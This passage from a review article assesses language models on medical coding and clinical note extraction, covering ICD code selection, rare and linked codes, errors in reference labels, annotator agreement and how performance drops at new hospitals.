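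Soroush and colleagues accept part of the objection, listing lookup tools and further training among the methods they didn't test. But their task was also easier than real coding in one respect, because each model received the official wording for a single condition, whereas a coder has to work out from a long summary which conditions to look up.

### Choosing from search results

de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models as medical code selectors*, tested the reply directly. They used 437 short search phrases in Brazilian Portuguese and a smaller system, the *International Classification of Primary Care* (ICPC-2), which has about 1,300 categories. A search engine compared each phrase with 73,563 known expressions and returned a ranked list. The model then had to pick one code from the list or leave the answer blank.

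Of 33 models, 28 had an F1 above 0.8, and the best, GPT-4.5 Preview, reached 0.874. GPT-4o scored only 0.427 without the search results. This supports the objection to testing memory, but most of the improvement comes from the search engine. A program that always took the first search result scored 0.804, so the best language model added only 0.07. The published gains for GPT-4o imply that it scored between 0.70 and 0.74 with the results, worse than always taking the first one.

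The F1 scores also look better than the answers were. The researchers counted a wrong code as a false positive but not also as a missed code. If a system answers every query and gets a share $a$ right, its F1 under this rule is

$$F_1=\frac{2a}{2a+(1-a)}=\frac{2a}{1+a}$$

An F1 of 0.804 therefore means that the first search result was right for 294 of the 437 phrases, or 67%. By the same formula, the best model was right for about 78%. The models rarely left an answer blank. In 51% of the false positives, the model chose a code from a list that contained no suitable one, either because the phrase was too vague or because the search had failed.

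Picking a code for a short phrase is only part of coding a clinical note. Soni, Murtaza and colleagues (2026), in *Tasks over Application Manuals*, gave GPT-5 the index, the code list and the official rules, and asked it to code 1,000 discharge summaries with an average of about 13 codes each. They tested four ways for it to consult the manuals, from a single search to a system of specialised agents. Precision was between 52% and 60%, and recall was between 27% and 37%. GPT-5 got the complete set of codes right for at most 1% of the summaries.

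The 1% figure sounds worse than it is, because a system that handled each of 13 codes correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole set right only about half the time. The low recall is more worrying, although the search-based prompts included an instruction to omit a code rather than guess, which probably made GPT-5 miss more codes. Soni and colleagues also examined 25 failed attempts in which GPT-5 browsed the manuals step by step. In 22 of them, it usually chose the wrong term or family of codes early and then reasoned consistently from that mistake. In the other 3, it stopped before checking all the secondary diagnoses.

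### Rare codes and linked codes

Yock and colleagues separated two difficulties that an overall score combines, one of which is the rarity of a code. They took 150 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a newer collection from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-III, and classed the codes as rare (up to 100 appearances in the training data), uncommon (101 to 1,000) or common (more than 1,000).

Some codes are also difficult because they come in linked sets. If a patient breaks a wrist falling from a ladder at home, the coder may need one code for the fracture, another for the fall and a third for the place. The final character of the injury code records the stage of treatment, and the code for the fall has to match it. The researchers tested this on 153 summaries containing 480 codes for injuries, poisonings and their external causes.

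They compared three kinds of system:

- PLM-ICD is a fine-tuned encoder that weighs the words of the summary separately for each code. The researchers trained it on MIMIC-IV.
- CodeSeeker is a prompted model that works through four fixed stages: analyse the note, locate possible codes, assign them and verify them.
- The free-form agent is a prompted model with nine tools for searching the index, reading code entries and consulting the rules. It decides for itself which tool to use next, and it can submit only codes that a search has returned.

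The micro F1 scores were:

| System | Rare | Uncommon | Common | Rare, injury set | Uncommon, injury set | Common, injury set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 0.227 | 0.471 | 0.656 | 0.256 | 0.375 | 0.435 |
| CodeSeeker, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.560 | 0.483 | 0.607 | 0.010 | 0.027 | 0.013 |
| CodeSeeker, GPT-5.2 | 0.341 | 0.353 | 0.436 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Free-form agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.354 | 0.425 | 0.577 | 0.276 | 0.363 | 0.280 |
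| Free-form agent, GPT-5.2 | 0.329 | 0.368 | 0.538 | 0.190 | 0.250 | 0.265 |

PLM-ICD was best on common codes but very weak on rare ones, as expected of a model that learns each code from examples. CodeSeeker with Claude Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well on rare codes because a written description can be enough for a prompted model to assign a code. The same workflow scored 0.22 lower with GPT-5.2, so the choice of model mattered a great deal.

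CodeSeeker almost completely failed on the injury set. Yock and colleagues attribute this to its fixed stages, which don't let it return to the index for the cause and place after it has found the injury. The free-form agent could go back, and it scored far higher. But PLM-ICD, which looks nothing up, did about as well as the agent on rare and uncommon injury codes and better on common ones. According to the study's text, the agent did better on uncommon injury codes, but in the results table PLM-ICD is slightly ahead, by 0.375 to 0.363, with widely overlapping confidence intervals.

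"Rare" here describes how often a code appears in one hospital's records. A common fracture can have a rare code because the code specifies the exact bone, side and stage of treatment. A rare disease may have no code of its own, in which case CMS and NCHS direct coders to an "other specified" code that it shares with other conditions. Even if every code were right, a researcher couldn't identify patients with that disease from the codes and would have to classify the notes directly.

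### Where correct codes are lost

A system can miss a correct code by never finding it or by finding it and not submitting it. The free-form agent with Claude Opus 4.6 found 59% of the correct rare codes and submitted about 40%. So for every 100 correct rare codes, it never found about 41 and rejected or overlooked another 19.

On the injury set, the agents missed codes mostly because their searches never returned them. This was true of 66% of the missed injury codes, 83% of the missed place codes and 86% of the missed codes for how the injury happened. Place codes are easy to overlook because the rules require them even when nothing in the note prompts a search. Once an agent had found the right base code, it rarely chose the wrong final character. The published breakdown leaves up to about a fifth of the misses unexplained.

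False positives had a different cause. The agents had read the official entry for 74% to 95% of these codes before submitting them. The codes were real, but the hospital's coders hadn't assigned them to that patient. Some may have been right, since hospital-assigned codes also contain errors. Looking up a code confirms that it exists and what it means, but the model still has to decide whether the condition belongs on the patient's list.

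Yock and colleagues also removed all the tools and asked the models to code from memory. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Codes | Precision, with tools | Precision, from memory | Recall, with tools | Recall, from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.317 | 0.127 | 0.399 | 0.322 |
| Uncommon | 0.467 | 0.245 | 0.391 | 0.341 |
| Common | 0.674 | 0.543 | 0.505 | 0.460 |
| Common, injury set | 0.333 | 0.267 | 0.241 | 0.028 |

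For rare codes, F1 fell from 0.354 to 0.182, mostly because precision dropped. Claude still found nearly a third of the correct rare codes, but about seven of every eight rare codes it produced were wrong. In the injury set, the tools mainly improved recall, because without them the model almost never produced the common codes for cause and place.

Tools made less difference to common codes, where Qwen 3.5 Plus scored slightly higher without them (0.566 against 0.546). The objection to Soroush and colleagues' test is therefore strongest for rare codes and linked codes. It doesn't fully explain the models' errors, though, because even with the tools, Claude missed about half of the common codes and 60% of the rare ones.

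Combining the two approaches didn't reliably help. When the agents could get suggestions from PLM-ICD, GPT-5.2 improved on rare codes but Claude got worse. Claude made 31% fewer index searches and put more of its effort into checking PLM-ICD's suggestions, which are weakest for rare codes.

### Training a generative model to code

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* that generative models are capable of better coding than their poor results from prompting suggest. They trained two small Qwen models on discharge summaries and their codes, in up to three stages.

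In the first stage, called supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the correct list of codes for each summary. The second used reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight lists for the same summary, and a program gave each list a reward $r_j$ equal to its F1 score. The program then compared each reward with the others:

$$A_j=\frac{r_j-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

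Training made lists with a positive $A_j$ more likely and lists with a negative $A_j$ less likely. A variant of this stage added hints that named some of the codes the model had previously missed. The model received no hints in the test.

These are the results on MIMIC-IV for the larger model, Qwen3-4B, in per cent:

| Method | Micro F1, 50 most common codes | Micro F1, full code set | Macro F1, full code set |
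|---|---|---|---|
| Best prompt | 11.7 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 73.0 | 52.0 | 20.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 73.6 | 58.6 | 20.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning with hints | 73.4 | 58.7 | 21.2 |
| PLM-ICD | 73.5 | 59.6 | 23.7 |

With prompting alone, Qwen3-4B scored 3.0, too low to be useful for coding, but training brought it close to PLM-ICD. That score is weak evidence about prompting in general, because Qwen3-4B is a very small model and could not look up codes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached an F1 of about 0.50 on common codes without looking them up.

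The table also shows how much the choice of codes affects a score. PLM-ICD's micro F1 was 14 points higher on the 50 most common codes than on the full set. Its macro F1 on the full set was only 23.7, because the many rare codes lower that average. These scores also exclude the hardest codes, since the researchers removed every code with fewer than ten training examples.

Reinforcement learning did little for rare codes, probably because the reward barely drops when the model misses one. If a summary has 13 codes and the model lists 12 of them with no mistakes, the reward is still 0.96. With the smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, this stage raised micro F1 from 49.5 to 53.3 but lowered macro F1 from 11.8 to 10.8. The hints, meant to correct this, raised both models' macro F1 a little, but PLM-ICD still scored higher. PLM-ICD also took much less computation to train, using one graphics processor,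 whereas a reinforcement learning run on the full code set took about 160 hours on four newer ones.

### Right category, wrong code

Cook and colleagues measured how scores change when the match has to be more exact. They work for Veradigm and Snowflake, two companies with a commercial interest in health data. They fine-tuned Llama 3 70B on synthetic notes to avoid exposing patient records. A language model wrote the notes around chosen codes. Software then searched for codes matching each part of a note, and a language model selected the reference labels.

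They tested the result in two ways. The first used 761 new synthetic notes with labels from the same process. For the second, clinical experts reviewed the labels on 100 synthetic notes about advanced illness, frailty and social circumstances, and the researchers scored the model against the labels that the experts accepted:

| Match required | F1, automatic labels | Precision, expert-accepted labels | Recall, expert-accepted labels | F1, expert-accepted labels |
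|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category | 0.864 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| Exact code | 0.704 | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Exact code and its location in the note | 0.629 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

F1 measured against the automatic labels fell from 0.864 for the category to 0.704 for the exact code. The model often identified the right kind of condition but got the details wrong. A researcher counting patients with heart failure needs only the category, but billing requires the full code.

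Even at category level, 60% of the model's codes were not among the labels the experts accepted, so most of the extra codes differed from those labels in more than detail. The experts could reject labels but not add any, so some of the extra codes may have been correct. Recall could also be too high, because a condition missed during labelling couldn't count against the model. Real notes are also likely to be messier than synthetic ones.

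In Soroush and colleagues' test, nearly 87% of GPT-4's wrong ICD-10-CM answers had at least three correct characters in a row. If those runs began with the first character, as the researchers' discussion implies, GPT-4 chose the right three-character category for about 91% of the descriptions. Its measured accuracy at recalling ICD-10-CM codes can therefore be 34% if the test counts every code equally, 76% if it samples codes by use, or 91% if it accepts the right category.

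## How trustworthy are the labels that models are scored against?

Reference labels can contain enough errors to change a study's conclusion. In a 2026 study of cancer imaging reports, oncologists re-examined 64 disputed labels for treatment response and overturned 14. With the revised labels, a model that had failed the study's test against human accuracy passed it. Billing codes are often a weaker standard, because they leave out many conditions that the notes describe.

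Label errors usually make a good model look worse than it is, but they can make it look better if it has learned the same mistakes or if the annotators saw its answers before labelling the notes.

### Where the labels come from

| Source | How people produce the labels | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Billing codes | Coders assign them under official rules, mainly for payment | They omit many documented conditions and may rest on documents the model never receives |
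| Disease registry | Staff copy facts from the notes into a form | Blank fields and copying mistakes |
| One annotator | One person reads each note | No second opinion reveals slips or personal habits |
| Two annotators with adjudication | Two people label each note independently, and an expert settles disagreements | Mistakes that both people make stay in |
| Experts reviewing model output | An expert accepts or corrects the model's labels | The expert may agree too readily and overlook what the model missed |

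Payment gives hospitals a reason to look harder for some diagnoses than for others. *Large Language Models Improve Coding Accuracy and Reimbursement* tested GPT-o3-mini on the records of 100 newborns in intensive care and estimated that using it could raise revenue by 18%.

Registries have a different purpose, but busy staff still fill them in. Nachbar, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, compared the notes of 100 prostate cancer patients at a German hospital with the patients' entries in MOMENTUM, a multi-centre registry for a type of MRI-guided radiotherapy. For the ten patients in their test set, about 7.5% of the registry values needed correction. Among the other 90 patients, they checked 24 cases where the registry had no date for a patient's first ECOG score (a rating of how well someone manages daily activities)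 but Llama 3.1 8B had supplied one. The notes contained a date in 23 cases, and the model's date was right in 14. A score that treated the registry as correct would count all 14 as errors.

### How label errors change a score

Suppose a yes-or-no classifier is truly 95% accurate and 8% of the reference labels are wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent, the classifier is no more likely to fail on a note with a wrong label than on any other. It then appears correct when it and the label are both right or both wrong:

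$$0.95\times0.92+0.05\times0.08=0.878$$

Its apparent accuracy is 87.8%, about seven points too low. Even a perfect classifier would score only 92%.

Errors are rarely independent, because a confusing note can mislead both the annotator and the model. Let $A$ be the true accuracy, $e$ the share of labels that are wrong, and $s$ the share of notes on which both are wrong. Then

$$\text{apparent accuracy}=A-e+2s$$

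For the same classifier and labels, the result depends on how many of the classifier's errors coincide with label errors:

| Share of the classifier's errors that match a label error | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.0% |
| 8% (independent errors) | 87.8% |
| 50% | 92.0% |
| 80% | 95.0% |
| All | 97.0% |

In the last row, the classifier looks better than it is, scoring five points higher than a perfect one would. Fine-tuned encoders are especially likely to benefit in this way, because they usually train on labels from the same annotators or coders who labelled the test set. Some of an encoder's lead over a prompted model may therefore come from reproducing those people's mistakes.

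### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Researchers rarely know how many labels are wrong, but they can measure how often two people disagree. In the multiple sclerosis study, for example, the student and the neurologist agreed on 90% of decisions. Raw agreement can mislead when a condition is rare, since two people who nearly always answer "absent" will agree most of the time even if they never pick the same positive note. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

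$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Mata, Pachón and colleagues (2025), in *Multicriteria Optimization of Language Models for Heart Failure With Preserved Ejection Fraction*, give the counts needed for a worked example. Two specialists in medical documentation labelled 15,304 Spanish hospital documents for a type of heart failure in which the heart still pumps out a normal share of its blood:

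| | Second annotator: present | Second annotator: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: present | 700 | 195 | 895 |
| First annotator: absent | 499 | 13,910 | 14,409 |
| Total | 1,199 | 14,105 | 15,304 |

They agreed on 14,610 documents, so $p_o$ is 0.9547. Chance agreement is

$$p_e=\frac{895\times1{,}199+14{,}409\times14{,}105}{15{,}304^2}=0.8723$$

and kappa is

$$\kappa=\frac{0.9547-0.8723}{1-0.8723}\approx0.645$$

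Mata and colleagues call this substantial agreement, although both annotators marked heart failure in only 700 of the 1,394 documents where at least one did. A cardiologist settled the other 694 and marked heart failure as present in 440 of them, for a total of 1,140 positive documents. The article's table of training and test data lists 1,451 positives, 311 more, among the same 15,304 documents.

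Some apparent model errors in this study were disagreements about the rules. One document described an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs on an X-ray but never named heart failure, which the annotation recorded as present. Mata and colleagues considered inferring the diagnosis from these findings valid clinical reasoning, but their written guidelines didn't say that the findings alone were enough. Three models answered "absent", which fits the guidelines, and each answer was scored as a missed case. The models probably weren't applying the guidelines, since they had learned from labelled documents. They may have seen too few similar examples.

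### Cancer imaging reports coded twice

Passweg, Schwenke and colleagues (2026), in *Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models*, measured human agreement before scoring any model. They took 400 German-language reports on 317 cancer patients at University Hospital Basel. Medical students and doctors coded every report twice, independently and with the same written guidelines. The last column here follows from the published agreement and kappa:

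| Task | Agreement | Kappa | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary diagnosis, from 28 categories | 91.5% | 0.90 | about 15% |
| Metastasis present or absent at each site | 96.6% | 0.77 | about 85% |
| No visible tumour | 80.5% | 0.62 | about 49% |
| Response to treatment | 76.2% | 0.68 | about 26% |

Metastasis had the highest raw agreement but not the highest kappa, because most sites had no metastasis and "absent" was usually correct. Response to treatment was hard for people to label too, because many reports used ambiguous wording or left out a definite conclusion.

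A senior oncologist settled the disagreements. The researchers then used 100 reports to develop prompts and 300 to test five models running on the hospital's own computers. These are the results for the humans, the best model and the weakest model on each task:

| Task | Humans | Best model | Weakest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metastasis | 98.4% | 97.6% (gpt-oss-120B) | 95.7% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Response to treatment | 86.0% | 78.3% (gpt-oss-120B) | 65.9% (Mistral Small 24B) |

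Passweg and colleagues tested whether models were non-inferior to humans, meaning less than 5 percentage points worse in accuracy. They set this limit before the study. A model passed if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy was above −5. For metastasis, gpt-oss-120B was 0.8 points less accurate than the humans, with an interval from −1.3 to −0.3, and all five models passed. For treatment response, it was 7.7 points less accurate, with an interval from −11.6 to −3.8, and all five models failed.

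The pass on metastasis is less impressive than it sounds because only 193 of the 2,634 test labels were positive. A program that always answered "absent" would be 92.7% accurate, 5.7 points below the human coders. The published precision and F1 imply that gpt-oss-120B missed about a quarter of the metastases, while the coders missed about 9%.

The human accuracy figures also partly result from how the researchers built the reference standard. When both coders gave the same answer, that answer became the correct label, so both were right by definition. When they disagreed on a present-or-absent question, the oncologist's decision made one of them right. Average human accuracy therefore had to equal the agreement rate plus half the disagreement rate. For metastasis, that is 96.6% plus 1.7%, or 98.3%, almost exactly the published figure. The coders could have shared many mistakes without lowering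 this average. Models did not have this advantage because their answers did not help set the labels.

To check the labels, two senior oncologists reviewed every case where gpt-oss-120B disagreed with the reference standard, without knowing which answer came from which source. Of the 64 such cases in each task, the oncologists overturned 16 of the metastasis labels and 14 of the treatment response labels. With the revised labels, gpt-oss-120B met the non-inferiority limit for treatment response as well.

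That second result probably overstates the model's performance. The oncologists reviewed only the cases where the model disagreed with the labels, so any mistakes it shared with the human coders were not corrected. A fairer review would also include a random sample of cases where the model and the labels agreed.

Some labels can't be recovered from the text, even when clinicians agree closely on them. In *Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring*, three clinicians scored the burden of other illnesses from 200 patients' diagnosis lists, and their scores agreed almost perfectly. Yet between 22% and 32% of the models' discrepancies with the clinicians' consensus came from lists too incomplete for any classification.

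### What billing codes would count as errors

A May 2026 study, *Augmenting Structured Diagnoses through Effective Use of Pre-trained Large Language Models*, scored a model and the recorded codes against the same experts. The researchers used gpt-oss to assign ICD-10-CM codes to outpatient notes for patients aged up to 21. Clinical experts reviewed 130 of the notes:

| Source of diagnoses | Precision, exact code | Recall, exact code | Precision, category | Recall, category |
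|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Recorded codes | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.43 |

The recorded codes were rarely wrong but missed nearly three quarters of the exact diagnoses. For every 100 diagnoses that the experts accepted, the records contained 27, plus about 2 wrong codes. The model produced 49 correct codes and about 9 wrong ones.

If a researcher scored the model against the recorded codes, at most 29 of its 58 codes could match, so its precision would appear to be 50% or lower instead of 84%. At least 20 of its correct diagnoses would count as false alarms. A perfect model that listed all 100 diagnoses would do even worse, with an apparent precision of 27%. A model that had learned to omit the same diagnoses as the coders would appear to perform best.

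Across all the notes in the study, the model's exact codes matched the recorded ones only 18.7% of the time.

Coders are sometimes right to leave out a diagnosis, because the official rules exclude conditions that didn't affect the patient's care. The diagnoses the model missed also tended to be ones the reviewer rated as less important or less certain. The short list of codes may be right for billing, but it is a poor standard for finding every patient with a condition.

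One way around the problem is to judge the labels against an outcome that nobody had to annotate. Lee, Martin and colleagues (2026) compared how well different sources of patient data predicted death in hospital. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, an algorithm based on diagnosis codes scored 0.66, human chart review 0.71 and an algorithm based on the electronic record 0.76. The electronic record algorithm's higher score doesn't prove that it labels diseases most accurately, because it can also take account of how severe a disease is.

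### Label errors in MIMIC

Many of the coding benchmarks use MIMIC, the Boston hospital data, and treat its billing codes as correct. Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020) questioned this in *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard for the MIMIC-III Clinical Coding*. They estimated that having two coders recode all 52,726 admissions would take about 115 weeks and cost $316,000, so they used software instead.

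Their program, MedCAT, recognises medical terms and links them to codes. They used it to look for the 400 most common codes in the list of discharge diagnoses, which 92% of the summaries contained. They counted a possible omission whenever MedCAT found a listed diagnosis without a matching code in the hospital's records. For the ten most common codes, between 0% and 35% of occurrences appeared to be missing. Ordinary high blood pressure had 3,312 possible omissions, or 16%.

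The 35% is the highest figure for a single common code, not the error rate for the whole dataset. A PhD student and a qualified coder checked 1,580 of the possible omissions and judged 88% correct. Some of the remaining gap may reflect proper coding. Under the ICD-9 rules, for example, high blood pressure with chronic kidney disease takes a combined code, so the ordinary code should be absent. But the method couldn't find diagnoses that both MedCAT and the coders had missed, and it read only one section of each summary.

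*From Documents to Spans* (2026) points out that the hospital's coders worked from the full chart, while the public MIMIC-IV release provides the discharge summaries but omits other documents. Many codes therefore have no support in the text available to models. A model loses recall by correctly leaving out such a code and gains recall by guessing it from the patient's other illnesses.

#### When a model matches the codes better than coders do

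Kim and Ganapathi (2021), in *Read, Attend, and Code*, hired two certified coders to recode 508 MIMIC-III summaries. The coders chose 12% of the codes the hospital had assigned. A model trained on other MIMIC-III summaries chose 55% of them.

Kim and Ganapathi, who worked for the company AKASA, say they don't claim superhuman accuracy. Their model had learned how this hospital coded from tens of thousands of examples, while the coders were new to the hospital. The coders also had about 30 hours, so each must have finished at least eight summaries an hour, compared with the 2.5 full charts an hour that the article gives as typical. The result shows how well a model can reproduce one hospital's coding habits, including any regular mistakes.

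#### Attempts to replace the labels

Several teams have produced better-checked labels on a smaller scale. *Code Like Humans* (2025) uses MDACE, in which annotators recoded 302 inpatient charts from MIMIC-III and marked the passage supporting each code. Agreement was 0.97 after adjudication, on a scale similar to kappa, so the figure doesn't show how often the annotators agreed on their own. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (Yuan, Strong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of 207 outpatient notes from outside MIMIC, each labelled by two expert annotators, with arbitration.

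Relabelling notes can change the rules for what counts as a correct diagnosis. For *MedicalBench*, Yang, Lyng and colleagues (2026) asked medically trained annotators whether MIMIC-IV summaries supported particular codes. One summary never mentioned kidney failure but listed three drugs that patients with failing kidneys often take. The annotators accepted the diagnosis and GPT-5 rejected it. Searle and colleagues note that coders are not allowed to infer a diagnosis that nobody has written down, so GPT-5's answer was right for billing even though it was wrong for this benchmark.

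GPT-5's recall rose from 24% to 50% when the prompt included an instruction to consider indirect evidence. The best models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, reached an F1 of only 0.62. But Yang and colleagues drew their candidate positives from codes that two earlier models had rejected, so we can infer little from this score about how the models perform on ordinary notes.

### When annotators see the model's answer first

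Reviewing a model's labels often takes less work than starting from scratch, but it can lead the reviewer to repeat the model's errors. The reviewer starts from a plausible suggestion and looks for reasons to keep it, which psychologists call anchoring. Suppose a model is 90% accurate, and a reviewer corrects 60% of its errors and accepts the other 40%. The finished labels are then wrong on 4% of notes, and on each of those notes they match the model's answer. Scored against these labels, the model appears 94% accurate.

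Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how model suggestions affect human labelling. They asked 410 crowdworkers to label themes in conversations about health and local problems, some with suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B and others without help. The suggestions didn't save time, but workers who saw them felt more confident and often adopted them. The models scored significantly higher when they were evaluated against the assisted labels. These tasks were subjective and non-medical, though radiologists also followed wrong suggestions in the mammography experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*.

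Bias can also affect more objective tasks. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked AI-labelled tables of emissions data, and their attitudes towards AI affected how they treated the AI's suggestions. Offering the best performers extra pay made no meaningful difference.

Existing codes may influence annotators in the same way. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) describes a dataset whose annotators received MIMIC-IV summaries and the hospital's codes for them. For most summaries, the annotators' final codes overlapped almost completely with the hospital's. The MDACE annotators, who coded independently, produced a noticeably different mix of codes, although automatic conversion between ICD versions may explain part of the difference.

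Showing annotators a language model's draft labels doesn't always anchor them to those labels. In *Digital Registrar*, Chow, Chang and colleagues (2026) had two pathologists label 893 pathology reports while seeing a model's draft, and 196 of the same reports without it. Kappa, a measure of agreement, was on average only 0.015 higher with the draft. The pathologists may have remembered some reports, which would make the two rounds more alike. The reports also often state facts such as tumour stage outright, which makes a wrong draft easy to spot. Anchoring is probably a bigger risk for labels like treatment response, where even two people working independently often disagree.

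## Does a result hold in another hospital, with another prompt or after a model update?

A result often holds only in part. When researchers moved trained models to a new hospital without retraining them, F1 fell by 0.04 to 0.31. Rewording the prompt changed some small models' F1 by more than 0.2. Repeating an identical test made much less difference, about one percentage point in the best-documented case.

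Several things usually change at once between a published test and a hospital's own use. A clean test changes one and keeps the rest fixed:

| What changes | Test that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Hospital and writing style | Run the unchanged model on another hospital's notes, and compare it with a model trained there |
| Patient mix | Compare recall and specificity for each condition and patient group |
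| Language | Use the same notes in translation, or several hospitals for each language |
| Time | Score later notes from the same hospital, quarter by quarter |
| Prompt wording | Give one model the same notes with several prompts |
| Chance variation | Repeat the identical test |
| Model version | Keep the notes and the prompt, and swap the model |

### How far scores fall at a new hospital

Three studies from 2026 measured the drop in performance when models that read notes were used at a new hospital. *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models* tested a version of Mistral-24B, fine-tuned at a sleep centre in Bern, on 250 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries. *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM* compared how coding models performed at the hospital that tried them in live use and at a second hospital. In *Evaluating large language models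 for clinical note processing*, Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues (2026) trained encoders on public US notes to mark medical problems, treatments and tests. The team, from Oxford and a Pakistani cancer hospital, then ran the encoders on the hospital's notes.

| Model and task | F1 at home | F1 at the new site | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B, other illnesses | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| PLM-ICD, full ICD-10-CM codes | 0.678 | 0.573 | 0.11 |
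| BioMistral, full ICD-10-CM codes | 0.754 | 0.620 | 0.13 |
| BERT, full ICD-10-CM codes | 0.421 | 0.115 | 0.31 |
| BioBERT, problems, treatments and tests | 0.867 | 0.697 | 0.17 |
| GatorTron, problems, treatments and tests | 0.838 | 0.580 | 0.26 |

BERT's precision on full codes fell from 0.88 at the first hospital to 0.14 at the second, where most of the codes it assigned were wrong. Its precision there on the 50 most common codes was still 0.81, so the drop was among the rarer codes.

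Local writing habits can cause such drops. Doctors in Bern often record a stroke patient's risk factors together in one section instead of listing each as a diagnosis, and a model trained on their notes may rely on that layout. An external test also covers only the conditions in its notes. In *Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging-large language model Meta AI*, a study of heart-scan reports, 2 of the 31 conditions never appeared in the external set, so the average F1 of 0.78 excludes them.

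#### Harder notes or a poor fit?

A lower score at a new hospital can mean that its notes are harder for any model, or that this model doesn't fit them. Training a second model on local notes separates the two. Let $S_{\text{home}}$ be the original score, $S_{\text{moved}}$ the same model's score at the new site, and $S_{\text{local}}$ the score there of a model trained on local notes:

$$S_{\text{home}}-S_{\text{moved}}=(S_{\text{home}}-S_{\text{local}})+(S_{\text{local}}-S_{\text{moved}})$$

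The first bracket measures the part of the drop due to harder notes, and the second measures the part due to poor fit. When Hasheminasab and colleagues trained BioBERT on Pakistani notes, it scored 0.832 on the Pakistani test set, so poor fit accounts for about four fifths of its drop. The locally trained BioBERT also fit the US notes poorly, scoring only 0.593. The Pakistani test set had just 60 notes.

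*Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes* (2026) found the opposite pattern. Its system detects self-harm in the short notes that nurses write when a patient arrives. The score was PR AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly average precision across all levels of recall. It was 0.887 at the Melbourne hospital that supplied the training notes, 0.884 at a second hospital and 0.816 at a third. A classifier trained at the third hospital reached only 0.824 there, so retraining would gain almost nothing.

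GPT-3.5 appeared to do better on the Pakistani hospital's notes than on the public ones, with an F1 of 0.910 compared with 0.767, even though it had no local training. Hasheminasab and colleagues suggest that its broad training text helped it cope with unfamiliar styles. But its scores may not be comparable with the encoders', because they may have been averaged differently. GPT-3.5's published recall equals its accuracy in every test, as it would if recall were a weighted average over categories, while the encoders' recall and accuracy differ.

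### Time and place tested separately

Rozova, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection*, tested an older type of self-harm classifier, based on word counts and decision trees, on much larger sets of notes. They trained it on notes from 2012 to 2017 at the Royal Melbourne Hospital and left it unchanged afterwards:

| Measure | Melbourne, 2012–2017 | Melbourne, 2018–2021 | Regional hospital, 2012–2021 |
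|---|---|---|---|
| Notes tested | 79,823 | 329,655 | 316,877 |
| PR AUC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Precision | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Recall | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| AUROC | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Performance fell less over four more years at the same hospital than it did at a regional hospital 150 kilometres away. Prevalence can't explain the fall in precision, because self-harm was slightly more common at the regional hospital. The published figures imply that the share of notes without self-harm that were wrongly flagged rose from about 0.3% to 0.5%. Such a change barely affects AUROC, so a study that reported only AUROC would have missed the problem.

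The regional notes were about twice as long, and patients there more often seemed to have overdosed on medication. The classifier had been trained on notes from a hospital with a different mix of cases and different wording for them.

Performance in some periods was also worse than the overall figures suggest. In Melbourne, recall dipped in early 2020, when the pandemic began, and then stabilised. At the regional hospital, precision was low from early 2017 until early 2019, and recall began to decline again in the second half of 2020.

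Retraining worked but required a lot of labelling. A model trained only on regional notes needed all six years of them, from 2012 to 2017, to reach a PR AUC of 0.85, and Rozova and colleagues estimate that labelling those notes would take 6,320 person-hours. Adding the same notes to the Melbourne training set produced a PR AUC of only 0.81.

### Eight hospitals and three languages

*The potential of Generative Pre-trained Transformer 4 (GPT-4) to analyse medical notes*, published in January 2025, covered more countries but far fewer notes. Eight university hospitals each supplied seven. GPT-4 answered 14 questions about each note, such as whether the patient had COVID-19 on admission and whether it was the main reason for the stay. Two physicians from the same hospital then judged each answer. Both accepted 622 of the 784 answers, or 79%. Subtraction from the published totals gives the figures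 for Singapore and the United States:

| Hospitals | Language of notes | Answers both physicians accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore (1) | English | 88 of 98 (90%) |
| Colombia (1) | Spanish | 86 of 98 (88%) |
| Italy (1) | Italian | 82 of 98 (84%) |
| United States (5) | English | 366 of 490 (75%) |

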